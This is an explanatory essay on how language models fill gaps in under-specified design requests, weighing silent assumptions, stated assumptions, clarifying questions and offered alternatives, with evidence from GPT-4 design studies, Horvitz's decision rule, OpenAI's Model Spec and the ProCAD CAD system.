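# How language models fill gaps in under-specified design requests, and what this does to users' choices

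## What a model can do when a design request leaves details open

A large language model is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language with text, code or data files. People increasingly use such models to design things such as furniture, machine parts, software, screen layouts and pictures. Almost no design request specifies every detail. Someone who wants a bookshelf may give its height and width but forget the thickness of the boards. The bookshelf can't be built without that measurement, so the model has to deal with the omission somehow.

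A request is *under-specified* if several materially different designs would satisfy its wording. Most design requests are under-specified, partly because designers tend to say what they want but not how to achieve it, according to *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025). People who build and study design tools disagree about what the model should do next. Some want it to fill in the missing details and deliver a draft the user can correct, some want it to ask questions first, and others want it to show several alternatives and let the user pick. The choice between these approaches depends largely on questions that researchers can test: whether models notice missing details, whether telling users about an assumption helps them catch a wrong one, whether a single finished proposal narrows what people go on to explore, and whether asking questions also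 influences users' choices.

### One table, 1,024 designs

Suppose a user asks for a dining table 160 cm long, 80 cm wide and 75 cm high, with no other details. Someone still has to decide how thick the top and legs are, whether the legs are round or square, how far in from the edge they stand, and what material to use. Each of these is a *gap*, a detail that the request leaves open and the design must settle. In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a simpler version of this request that specified only the table's overall size.

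The user never mentioned the length of the legs, but it is not on the list of gaps because it follows from the table's height and the thickness of the top. If a 75 cm table has a 3 cm top, its legs must be 72 cm long. If the model guesses the thickness wrong, the legs will also be the wrong length, and that length will look calculated even though it depends on a guess.

A *parameter* is an adjustable quantity or option of a design, such as a thickness, a material or (in a program) a software library. Makatura and colleagues explain the idea with two computer files that describe the same gear. In one, the thickness is only implicit in a series of coordinates, so making the gear thicker means changing several numbers. The other has a variable called gear_thickness, so changing one number is enough. Parameters can be continuous, like the thickness, or discrete, like the number of teeth. Setting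 a lower and an upper bound for each parameter defines a *design space*, the set of all designs reachable by varying the open parameters.

The table has five open parameters. If each has four sensible values (for example, a top 2, 3, 4 or 5 cm thick, or made of pine, oak, plywood or steel), there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible tables. A model that simply answers the request returns one of them. With ten open parameters, there would be more than a million.

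A good model fills gaps with usual choices, but the more gaps it fills, the less likely it is that every choice matches the user's. If each of the model's five values has an 80% chance of being the one the user would have chosen, independently of the others, the chance that all five match is 0.8^5, or about 33%. About two users in three would therefore get a table that differs in at least one respect from the one they would have chosen.

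Such a mismatch matters much more for some gaps than for others. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, work this out for topology optimization, a method in which a computer decides where to put material inside a given outline to make the part as stiff as possible for the amount of material used. They call an unresolved quantity, such as the position of a load, a *slot*, and a complete choice of values for all slots a *reading*. The *default reading* is the one a workflow would adopt without asking. In these terms, the dining table has five slots and 1,024 readings, and a model that answers without comment adopts its default reading.

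Yang and Wang use a toy problem to show why a wrong default can be costly even when it looks harmless. Two springs share one unit of material. The first gets x and the second gets 1 − x, and the stiffness of each spring is the cube of its share. The loads on them are θ² and (1 − θ)², where θ is a number that the problem description failed to give. The compliance of the pair, meaning how far it yields under the load (lower is better), is then

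θ⁴ / x³ + (1 − θ)⁴ / (1 − x)³.

The best design always sets x equal to θ, which gives a compliance of exactly 1 whatever θ is. But if the designer assumes θ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.2, the compliance is 3.29, or 229% worse than it needed to be. Someone who compared only the best achievable results would miss this and conclude that θ makes no difference.

In a less artificial test, Yang and Wang reconstructed 36 structural problems from published papers that had left something out, and listed 134 possible readings of them. They counted a design as failing at a reading if its compliance was more than 5% above that of the best design they could compute for that reading. In 26 of the 36 tasks, the design for the default reading failed at one or more of the other readings. In the other ten it passed at every reading, so on this measure the gap did no harm and asking about it would have wasted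 the user's time. Yang and Wang wrote the lists of readings themselves and used a simulated user (a program that returns a stored correct answer) instead of a person. Their figures therefore measure how sensitive structures are to missing details, but not yet how designers behave.

### Four responses to the same request

Faced with the dining table, a model can do roughly four things.

A model can make a *silent choice*, picking a value for a missing detail without saying that it chose. For example, it can return a finished table with a 3 cm top and square oak legs when the request specified neither. The user gets a table immediately but has to measure the top to learn its thickness. Missing details are also hard to spot from the wording of the request, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses this to distinguish under-specified requests from ambiguous ones. "An oak-coloured table"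 is ambiguous because the user may mean the wood or only the shade, and a careful reader can see both meanings in the phrase. But no word in the phrase would alert that reader to the missing thickness. In a long conversation, an assumption from an early turn shapes every later turn and may come to light only in the final answer, if at all.

The model can also return exactly the same table and add a note that it assumed a 3 cm top and oak (a *stated assumption*). The user can then object, if they read the note and know enough about tables to judge the assumption.

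The model can also ask the user a *clarifying question* before it settles the design. With four values per parameter, each answer cuts the remaining designs to a quarter, so five answers reduce 1,024 designs to one. But answering takes the user's time, and many people who want a table have no opinion on how far its legs should be from the edge.

Finally, the model can present *offered alternatives*, two or more concrete values or designs side by side. Three tables are a tiny sample of 1,024, but they show the user that something can vary. Any feature all three share is still a choice the user doesn't see. If the tops are 2, 3 and 5 cm thick and all are oak, the user can choose among thicknesses, but the model has chosen the material without saying so.

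A model gives *unprompted clarification* when it points out a gap in the request without being asked, whether by stating an assumption, asking a question or offering alternatives. The term excludes silent choices, in which the model fills the gap without telling the user.

Working systems mix these responses. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reproduces the instructions for several versions of a language agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, in this case setting up structural problems from a written brief. One version is not allowed to ask questions and is told: "where the brief is silent, choose a reasonable value and state it." Another combines clarifying questions with offered alternatives. It must ask whenever the brief is ambiguous or silent on something that changes the design, and each question must include two to four concrete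 readings, with the full values each would give. For the table, it would ask whether the top should be 2, 3 or 5 cm thick and add that the legs would then be 73, 72 or 70 cm long.

Another version must label every item in the specification as *stated* (the brief gives it), *derived* (the agent computed it from numbers in the brief) or *assumed* (the agent chose it). The table's 160 cm would be stated and its top assumed. The leg length is harder to label, because the agent would compute it from one number the user gave and another it made up. A version that combines labels and questions may ask only about items it has labelled as assumed.

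### What GPT-4 did in 2023

The study by Makatura and colleagues gave the behaviour its name in the design literature. Its eighteen authors, most of them at MIT, wanted to know how far a general-purpose language model could help with the whole process of turning an idea into a manufactured object. They used GPT-4 through the ChatGPT interface, in versions released between 24 May and 19 July 2023, and tested it on five stages: generating a design, turning a design into a design space, preparing it for manufacture, evaluating its performance, and searching for the best design for a given purpose. They also built two of the results, a small wooden cabinet and a quadcopter that flew. Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2024) later published a first part of the work in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

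The paper lists nine recurring properties of GPT-4 from these trials: three capabilities, four limitations, and two *dualisms*, which could be either opportunities or drawbacks depending on the situation. One dualism was that GPT-4 did better the more context it received. The other was "unprompted responses", meaning that GPT-4 made inferences and suggestions beyond what the prompt specified. This term covers silent choices as well as unprompted clarification, and much of what the paper reports as good or bad about the behaviour depends on whether the user could tell that GPT-4 had made a choice.

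Their first example of the benefits is a table. They gave GPT-4 a function that draws a box of a given width, height and depth around a given point, and asked for a program that used only that function to build a table of a certain overall size. They didn't specify the dimensions of the individual legs or the thickness of the top. GPT-4 identified the missing dimensions, chose reasonable values, and wrote a program with five boxes, one for the top and four for the legs. When the researchers drew the result, the top was floating above the legs. They told GPT-4 how far to move the boxes, and had a table after two prompts in total. The dimensions GPT-4 had chosen were fine, but it had made a geometry mistake, as it did repeatedly throughout the study. The researchers liked that a user could start designing, and get something to react to, without first writing a perfect specification.

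Makatura and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a cabinet door with a handle on the right-hand side, without describing the handle. In one conversation it added a small block to the door, and in another it cut a small block out of the panel to make a recessed grip. In other trials it left the handle out and explained that the handle's size, shape and position would depend on details it did not have. The researchers count these differing responses as a strength because several distinct approaches may alert users to variations they would have overlooked.

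That reading is rather generous, because the approaches came from separate conversations, and only researchers who ran the request repeatedly saw them side by side. A user with one conversation would have received a block, a recess, or an explanation, and only the explanation pointed out the gap in the request. Similarly, when the researchers asked GPT-4 several times for a chair with four legs, it sometimes made the legs cylindrical and sometimes rectangular. If a value changes between runs of the same prompt, the request did not determine it, but a person who sees a single run has no way of knowing that.

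In a third case, GPT-4 handled much the same gaps in two ways, depending on the form of the answer. The researchers described a chair without naming its material and asked whether it could bear a certain load. GPT-4 assumed oak, supplied numerical properties for it, and stated further assumptions about the load and how the chair might fail. The researchers then asked for the same evaluation as a computer function. In the code, GPT-4 assumed that the load was centred on the seat and spread across all four legs, and it put a third of the total weight on the chair's back. It did not list all of these assumptions, so a reader had to infer some of them from the equations. To decide at what stress a material fails, GPT-4 used the most common criterion, von Mises, without mentioning that there are others.

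The best-known example is probably the "fworp", a word that researchers invented so that GPT-4 could not have seen it before. They described a fworp as an autonomous vehicle on wheels with a soft silicone body, and asked which parameters to consider and in what ranges. GPT-4 listed ten parameters: size and shape, weight, speed, battery life, load capacity, sensor range, durability of the casing, communication range, robustness and safety features. It gave ranges for eight of them. Weight, for instance, ran from 1 kg for a small consumer device to 50 kg or more for an industrial one, and speed from 1 to 20 km/h. Such a list is useful to someone who has a new idea but doesn't know where to begin. By giving ranges instead of a single finished design, GPT-4 also left the decision with the user.

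But the user had asked for parameters and ranges, so the trial shows that GPT-4 could lay out a design space on request and is weaker evidence that it would do so unasked. GPT-4's unprompted additions caused some confusion, because several of its "parameters" were really measures of performance. A designer cannot set a vehicle's load capacity directly, since it depends on the motor, the frame and so on, and the authors worried that a less experienced designer would look for a way to adjust it. The ranges also need some care. In other trials, GPT-4 derived its bounds from the typical proportions of the object. It would not let a rotated cylinder in a pen holder tilt below 45 degrees, because the pens would fall out, but it ignored whether the cylinder would collide with other parts.

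In 2023, GPT-4 did not always commit to one answer, but when it offered several, they could all share the same error. When asked for the best manufacturing process in four cases that differed in geometry, material, tolerance and quantity, it began each time with a range of options and gave a single recommendation only after further prompts. An expert approved three of the four recommendations. GPT-4 also answered a request for shelf brackets with a list of products, but all five brackets on its first list were tens of inches long, and the cabinet needed something under an inch.

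### The optimization algorithm that nobody chose

The clearest harmful cases come from the last of the five stages, which engineers call inverse design. The user says what the object should achieve, and an optimization algorithm searches the design space for the version that achieves it best. Different algorithms suit different problems. Some follow the slope of the objective downhill, which is fast but only works if the slope can be computed. Others repeatedly select and recombine the best of many candidates, which doesn't require a slope but usually takes far more trials.

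Many users in this situation do not know that their request has a gap. In these experiments, GPT-4 always filled it on its own. Makatura and colleagues report that it picked an algorithm and went straight to writing code, rarely gave a reason, and offered a choice of algorithms only when they explicitly asked for one. When they asked how to tune the settings of a 3D printer, for example, it recommended only one method, Bayesian optimization, but listed three software libraries that implement it.

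The researchers reported that GPT-4 found an adequate algorithm for almost every problem and could justify its choice when asked. The quadcopter was an exception. GPT-4 had to find the lengths of two frame bars that would let the quadcopter climb to one metre in the fewest simulation steps. It proposed a method that needs gradients, which the simulation did not provide. When asked for an alternative, it named one that works without gradients but can take a lot of computation. The researchers then told it to try a grid of lengths, which finished in reasonable time and showed that the bars should be as short as possible. GPT-4 evidently could have offered a workable alternative from the start, but it did so only after a user who knew that the first method was unsuitable asked for one.

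Besides choosing algorithms, GPT-4 formulated an optimization problem for a robot arm that had to reach a certain point. Without being explicitly asked for any of these elements, it added a constraint that the arm must touch the target, bounds on the parameters, and the objective of minimizing the total length of the links, as a stand-in for material cost. Makatura and colleagues value this because it spares users busywork. That is surely true for loose bounds, but a user who cared about the arm's speed or how much it could lift would have received a design optimized for the wrong objective. Makatura and colleagues also warn that a problem definition GPT-4 has completed on its own may be a poor fit for the user's real-world problem.

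GPT-4 could also lose values stated earlier in a conversation. While designing a chair for both stability and low volume, it suggested bounds for the parameters but left them out of the optimization code. When the researchers asked it to add them, it wrote different bounds. In another conversation, after a long discussion of a spoon's dimensions, they asked for a function to compute the spoon's breaking strength. GPT-4 wrote one that checked whether the spoon was a normal size. It calculated the stresses properly only when they specifically asked it to, and they remark that a novice might well have accepted the first version without question.

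Based on such episodes, the paper warns that a confident answer may suggest that the problem has only one correct algorithm, so that users never learn of other options, including better ones. If GPT-4 fills in the missing details and continues, users may follow it down "rabbit holes" and not discover an early mistake until late. The discussion of design generation adds more generally that when the model confidently invents an open detail instead of prompting the user to consider a range of options, it may limit or bias what the user explores. The general discussion near the end of the paper describes the model as sometimes "overly proactive" and says it may limit creativity. The paper lists no entry under "unprompted responses" for the three stages in between, although the oak chair and the manufacturing options both belong under that heading.

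This evidence is uneven. The researchers observed GPT-4's behavior directly and often reproduce it at length, but they also wrote the prompts, judged the answers and mostly reported illustrative conversations. Their case studies therefore can't show how often GPT-4 stated an assumption and how often it left it unstated. The model dates from 2023 and is long out of date, though current systems still seldom raise gaps. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that research a question and write up an answer, and every agent most often responded to an under-specified query by answering without recognizing that anything was missing.

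The study included no user experiment, so it provides no evidence of how filled gaps affect users. It did not compare people who received one confident design with people who received several, or count how many other designs either group went on to consider. Its claims about users are therefore hedged with "may" and "could". In 2023, it was a hypothesis that users explore less when a model fills the gaps for them. The hypothesis was plausible because designers are known for *design fixation*, a tendency to stay close to an example or a first idea even when it serves them badly. Researchers have since tested it on people.

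## The case for filling the gaps and delivering a draft

People who want a model to fill the gaps and deliver a draft usually argue that most gaps matter little to the user, that questions take time and attention, that novices can't answer technical questions, and that people often learn what they want by reacting to something concrete. The argument requires only that wrong guesses cause users less trouble, on average, than questions would.

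### What designers ask for

A designer can describe a result ("make the page easier to read") or set a parameter ("make the text larger"). Describing a result leaves every parameter open, and *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* suggests that designers usually describe results. The researchers had people tune three web applications: a social network, a question-and-answer board and a restaurant map. Each had five adjustable parameters, such as text size or icon transparency, and two measures of success, typically speed and accuracy. An optimization algorithm proposed eight promising settings at a time, and a language model picked the one that best matched the designer's typed request and explained its choice. Designers could also ignore the suggestion and move the sliders themselves.

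Thirty people used this tool in two experiments and typed 187 requests. Of these, 170 named an outcome, 31 named a parameter, and 26 named both, so 144 (77%) named an outcome but no parameter. One participant said they could ask for more accuracy without fully understanding how each parameter affected the result. If the tool had asked how transparent the icons should be, this participant would have had to work out how transparency affected the result, which they wanted to avoid.

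The count probably overstates how little designers care about parameters, because someone who doesn't mention a parameter may still have a preference about it. The count covers only typed requests, and anyone who wanted larger text could drag a slider instead. Requests for exact values also often failed because none of the eight candidates matched, which encouraged vaguer requests. One participant reported giving up on naming parameters because describing the result worked better.

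There is better evidence that specifying details is tiring. In the second experiment, twelve people compared typed requests with an earlier tool in which they marked the ranges of settings that the optimizer should avoid. They reported a lower workload with typed requests, and eight preferred typing. The quality of the designs did not differ significantly. All the participants had experience related to interface design, so novices would presumably find it even harder to specify ranges. However, participants felt more in control when they marked the ranges, and some were unsure how far the system was following their typed requests. The researchers concede that part of the reduction in workload may have come from handing over work, whatever the form of the request.

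The first experiment included a version in which the optimizer made every choice. Its designs scored higher than those people made by hand or with the language model's help, but only three of eighteen participants liked this version best. Twelve preferred the version in which they could make requests and adjust the suggestions. This favours a draft that users can change over one they have to accept. The scores in both experiments came from formulas that stood in for test users.

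Some participants also learned from suggestions they had not wanted. One was trying to raise user ratings regardless of revenue, and the system suggested a design with more ads. The participant found that the ads hurt ratings less than expected. If the system had first asked how many ads to show, the participant would probably have said "fewer" and continued to overestimate how much ads hurt ratings.

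*A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Kulkarni, Druga and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results with pictures. Fourteen employees of a large technology company, none of them professional designers, worked in pairs on graphic designs. In one 20-minute session they had only image search, and in another they also had an image-generating model. The model quickly filled in details that the prompts left open, and its pictures gave participants new ideas and led them to revise their prompts. Participants considered their work significantly more creative when they had the model, but two expert designers who rated the results without knowing which tools each pair had used found no significant difference. Participants also struggled to control details such as cropping and position. The study is weaker evidence for delivering a single draft, because participants were reacting to the eight pictures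 that the model returned for every prompt.

### When a question is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the standard way to decide between acting and asking, which is older than language models. It dealt with interfaces in which either the user or the software can take the next step. Mutlu's lecture slides for an interaction design course still present the paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that analysed each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

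Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value, such as the value of opening the calendar when the user wants it and the value of opening it when they don't. If the probability that the user wants the calendar is p, the expected value of opening it is

p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted).

The same formula, with different values, gives the expected value of asking and of doing nothing, and the program should pick the option with the highest expected value. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one. The program should therefore do nothing when p is low, ask when p is in the middle, and act when p is high. The boundaries depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on another task, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the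 program should act at a lower probability.

For a gap in a design, doing nothing is not an option, because a table top must have some thickness. The model can only guess or ask. Let p now be the chance that its guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question. Guessing loses (1 − p)L on average and asking loses c, so the model should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

This assumes that the user will answer correctly. If the user's answer is instead right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q)L, and the model should ask only when (q − p)L > c. If the user is no more likely than the model to be right, the question isn't worth asking, however small c is. This makes the argument about novices precise. Someone who has never heard of Bayesian optimization is unlikely to choose an algorithm better than the model would. But they could probably say whether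 they need a result in ten minutes or can leave the computer running overnight, and the answer would help the model choose. The argument therefore rules out asking novices technical questions, but not questions about outcomes.

The loss L depends heavily on whether the user notices the wrong guess. Let d be the chance that they notice, r the cost of repairing the mistake, and h the harm if it goes unnoticed. Then

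L = d × r + (1 − d) × h.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model guesses right 80% of the time, a question takes one minute, and the user can answer it correctly. Suppose also that a mistake takes five minutes to repair if the user notices it and wastes 120 minutes if not, perhaps because the user cuts boards to the wrong length.

| Chance that the user notices a wrong guess | Loss from a wrong guess | Expected loss from guessing | Accuracy at which guessing ties with asking |
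|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 80% |
| 90% | 16.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 93.9% |
| 50% | 62.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 98.4% |
| 0% | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 99.2% |

If users always notice errors, the expected loss from guessing is one minute, the same as for asking. If they notice only half the time, the expected loss is 12.5 minutes and asking is much better. In this example, making every error visible would help more than halving the model's error rate from 20% to 10%. Visibility alone would reduce the expected loss to one minute, while halving the error rate alone would reduce it to 6.25 minutes.

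But if an unnoticed mistake does no harm, so that h is zero, and users notice half of the wrong guesses, the expected loss from guessing is only half a minute, and the model should guess. h may be zero for the placeholder text on a web page, or the exact shade of a line in a rough sketch. The claim that most gaps don't matter means that h is small for most of them. It held for only ten of Yang and Wang's 36 structural problems, so anyone relying on the claim has to know what kind of design is involved.

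Horvitz also recommends ways to reduce the trouble a wrong guess causes. When LookOut guessed the wrong time for a meeting, the user was still in roughly the right part of the calendar and could correct the appointment from there. If the program couldn't work out a specific day and time, it showed a suitable week instead of making up a time. A model that designs furniture could similarly draw the table's proportions and leave the material blank until the user approves the shape.

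### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, mostly favours going ahead in ordinary conversation, with more caution when mistakes are hard to undo. According to the 27 October 2025 version, if the user's intent is unclear, a model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", while stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions".

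A robust answer is slightly different from a safe guess. A table top thick enough for any likely load is robust because it works whichever load the user had in mind. Choosing oak is only a guess, because the user may have wanted steel. When trade-offs such as speed against cost remain uncertain, the Spec tells models to make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios.

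For models that take actions on a user's behalf, the Spec puts more weight on "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". In one example, a user has told a coding tool to apply changes automatically and asks it to fix a memory leak. The model should make the change and report what it did. In another, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model should first present a plan, in which it assumes non-stop flights and proposes a budget of $4,000, and then wait for approval. The code fix is easy to reverse, but a wrong booking could cost money.

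In another example, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the recommended response is to offer to archive them instead. The model might still pick the wrong emails, but the user could get them back. Archiving reduces r and h in the formula without improving the guess.

OpenAI also argues for asking sparingly because users who must confirm every trivial step may get used to approving everything automatically. Besides taking time to answer, a question about the colour of the screws may therefore make the user less careful when asked about the load.

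The Spec also says that, by default, models must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and should be open about anything a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential". On a natural reading, a model that fills a gap with an exotic and expensive wood should say so, but needn't mention that it chose a 3 cm top. However, the model has to judge what would surprise the user, and it may get that wrong for the same reason it got the wood wrong.

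The Spec doesn't give a model a numerical threshold for when to ask. "As appropriate" leaves the model to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, much as Horvitz's program did but without explicit probabilities. In an earlier version of the Spec, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" was a guideline, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest type of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override them, so a company that builds a design tool on one of OpenAI's models could tell the model to ask about everything, or never to ask.

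OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Spec, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The summaries deal mainly with teenage users and, in August, with false premises and the limits of what models can do. Neither mentions a change to the rules on assumptions and questions, but both mention minor edits, so the current wording may differ. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still says that models acting on a user's behalf should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

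That article also describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models had overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests used text-only conversations and did not cover images or settings where the model takes actions, two of the areas where a badly filled gap can have serious consequences.

OpenAI has also made drafts easier to correct. In March 2026, according to its release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT became able to show a plan at the start of its work, so that users can redirect it before it finishes. OpenAI advertised this as a way for users to get what they want with less back and forth. A plan takes less of the user's time than a list of questions, and it can expose a wrong assumption while it is still easy to fix, provided that the plan includes the assumption and the user reads it.

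### When the user has no settled preference

A user may have no opinion about the thickness of a table top until they see a thick one next to a thin one, but the decision rule assumes that there is a right answer for the model to guess. Suppose a user would say 3 cm if asked, but would choose 5 cm after seeing both. The rule puts no value on options the user has never seen, so it treats a 3 cm top as a correct guess with no loss, even though the user would have been happier with the 5 cm one. A clarifying question wouldn't help, because the user would answer "3 cm".

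A defender of drafts can reply that people form such preferences by reacting to drafts, and that producing a new one takes very little time or effort. A carpenter who builds the wrong table loses days of work, but someone using a language model can ask for a thicker top and see the result shortly afterwards. With each draft, the user needs to think only about the features that bother them. The pairs in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues worked much like this when they revised their prompts in response to the pictures. The reply is strongest for sketches and screen layouts, where the user can see most of the choices and nothing else depends on them yet.

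The case for delivering a draft is weaker once other work builds on that draft. In the illustration above, suppose the user always notices a wrong guess, but only after cutting the wood, so the repair takes 60 minutes instead of five. The expected loss from guessing rises to 12 minutes, so asking a one-minute question would have been better. The same problem arises in software when other parts of a program come to depend on a library the model chose at the start.

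Being able to replace a draft easily also helps only users who ask for a new one. Someone who is content with a 3 cm top and has never considered a thicker one has no reason to ask, though experiments would be needed to find out whether people do so anyway. Even ten new drafts won't show users that oak was a choice if every draft uses oak.

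## The case for asking before designing

Suppose the plastic bracket under a fridge shelf breaks, and its owner asks a model to design a replacement for 3D printing. They give the bracket's length and width but forget the distance between its two screw holes. If the model guesses 40 mm and the holes in the fridge are 43 mm apart, the new bracket won't fit, and the owner finds out only after printing it. Under the decision rule above, the model should ask for the distance, because the loss from a wrong guess is large and the owner, who is far more likely than the model to have the right answer, can measure it in a few seconds.

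People who want models to ask first usually have cases like this in mind. They argue that a model should check a request for gaps before it designs anything, and ask about the ones that would spoil the result, which may not be all of them.

### ProCAD: one model asks and another draws

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, built a system of this kind for computer-aided design (CAD), in which engineers define parts as precise digital models. Their system, ProCAD, turns a written description of a part into a program in CadQuery, a tool for describing solid shapes in the Python programming language. Two language models divide the work:

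1. A clarifying agent reads the description and either accepts it or asks the user questions.
2. If it asked, it rewrites the description to include the user's answers.
3. A coding agent receives the finished description and writes the program.

One test description, of a block with an L-shaped cross-section, left out one coordinate of a corner and the block's thickness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, asked only about the corner, so the coding agent had to guess the thickness. ProCAD's clarifying agent asked about both and learned that the thickness was 73. The coding agent then reproduced the block almost exactly.

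Yuan and colleagues express the aim of the system as a reward:

R = −CD(y) − λ C(h)

Here y is the finished program and CD(y) is the *Chamfer distance* between the shape it produces and the correct shape. To compute it, software typically scatters points over both surfaces, measures the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, and averages the results, often after squaring them. A perfect copy scores close to zero. C(h) is the burden that the conversation h places on the user, such as the number of rounds, the amount of text or the waiting time. λ sets the weight of that burden relative to errors in the shape.

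For the L-shaped block, the Chamfer distance (multiplied by 1,000, as in most of the paper's results) was 2.98 after Claude asked one question and 0.06 after ProCAD asked two. If C(h) counts questions, the second question raised the reward as long as λ was below about 2.9. The paper doesn't give λ a value. Both models learned by imitating examples of good behaviour, not by training directly on the reward.

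To create these examples, the researchers started with existing CadQuery programs and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, describe each part. They then had GPT-5-mini rebuild the part from the description alone to check that nothing was missing, and CAD experts handled the parts that failed three times. This produced about 10,000 descriptions, and they trained the coding agent on 1,600 of them. They also had GPT-5-mini remove one or two dimensions from some descriptions and introduce contradictions into others. They trained the clarifying agent on 6,063 examples, of which 3,200 were complete, 1,550 lacked dimensions and 1,313 contained contradictions.

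The main test used 2,469 further descriptions, 1,000 of them complete. The user was simulated: GPT-5-mini answered each question from the original description.

| Model that asks | Model that writes the program | Mean Chamfer distance (× 1,000) | Median | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
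| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Compared with using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both the questions and the programs, ProCAD reduced the mean Chamfer distance by 79.9% and the share of invalid programs from 4.8% to 0.9%. Better questions account for most of the improvement in shape accuracy. Switching only the questions to ProCAD's cut the mean from 3.10 to 0.85, while switching only the coding agent cut it to 2.69. The medians are almost the same, so both systems got the typical part right, and ProCAD's advantage came from avoiding a minority of very bad results.

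The test favoured asking, however. The researchers kept a spoiled description only if it made their coding agent's result at least ten times worse, which removed every gap the agent would have filled well by guessing. The results therefore show that questions help when guesses fail, but not how often guesses fail. Chamfer distance is also a rather insensitive measure for engineering because it averages over the whole surface. A screw hole 3 mm out of place barely changes a large bracket's score, even though the bracket no longer fits.

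In a smaller test with 100 parts, people wrote the incomplete descriptions and answered the questions. ProCAD's questions again led to better shapes than Claude's, with a mean distance of 1.28 against 9.72. But 12.2% of the programs were invalid whichever model asked, and CAD experts gave ProCAD's questions a lower score (0.76 out of 1) than an automatic judge had given them in the main test (0.97). The people in this test had the complete description and a picture of the part, so they could look up every answer, which someone designing a part from scratch can't do.

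### Why ProCAD asks everything at once

Yuan and colleagues assume that users will answer any clear question correctly, so a model never needs a second round to check an answer or rephrase a question. If the model can also identify all the gaps from the start, it can ask all its questions in one message, and further rounds would only increase C(h). The best strategy is therefore either to accept the description immediately, or to ask everything in one message and accept the description once the user has answered.

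The researchers compared several ways of asking, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the clarifying agent and a simulated user. Asking everything at once gave a mean Chamfer distance of 1.87, and asking one question per round gave 1.96. Forcing the model to ask a follow-up barely changed the distance (1.85) but nearly tripled the time, from 9.8 to 27.5 seconds. Allowing only one question in total was much worse, at 4.07.

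A single round of questions works well here because the missing details were mostly numbers in an otherwise fixed shape, so the answer to one question had little effect on which others were needed. In less constrained design, one answer often affects which questions are needed next. For example, the type of hinge for a table only becomes relevant once the user has said that the table should fold.

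Even in this simple setting, the clarifying agent had trouble finding every gap. It fully resolved 98.2% of descriptions with one problem but only 77.1% of those with two, and in nearly all the failures it had asked too few questions. No description in the test had more than two problems, while the dining table had five open parameters. A user may not want to answer five questions, so a model also needs a way to decide which to ask first.

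### Choosing a question by what it rules out

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) propose asking the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about which design the user wants. Suppose the dining table can have round or square legs, be made of oak or pine, and have a top 3 or 5 cm thick. That makes eight designs. If the model assigns them equal probability, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers, each halving the options, are enough to identify the design.

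The question "Should the legs be round?" splits the eight designs into two groups of four. Either answer leaves four designs, which reduces the uncertainty by one bit, from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Now suppose the model asks, "Do you want the oak table with round legs and a 5 cm top?" This splits the designs 1/7. There is a 1/8 chance that the user says yes and no uncertainty remains, and a 7/8 chance that they say no and seven designs remain. The expected remaining uncertainty is

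(1/8) × log₂ 1 + (7/8) × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.46 bits,

so this question gains only about 0.54 bits on average. With 4/4 questions, the model always finds the right table in three steps. If it names one table at a time, it needs 4.4 questions on average and may need seven.

Showing a user a finished draft and asking whether it is right is a 1/7 question, which counts against drafting first. But people seldom answer with a bare "no". A user who says "no, I wanted a thinner top" rules out four designs, as many as the answer to a good question would. The comparison also changes if some designs are more likely than others. If there is a 50% chance that the user wants the oak table with round legs and a 5 cm top, asking about that table gains a full bit of information, so a model that can guess well loses nothing by starting with the most likely design.

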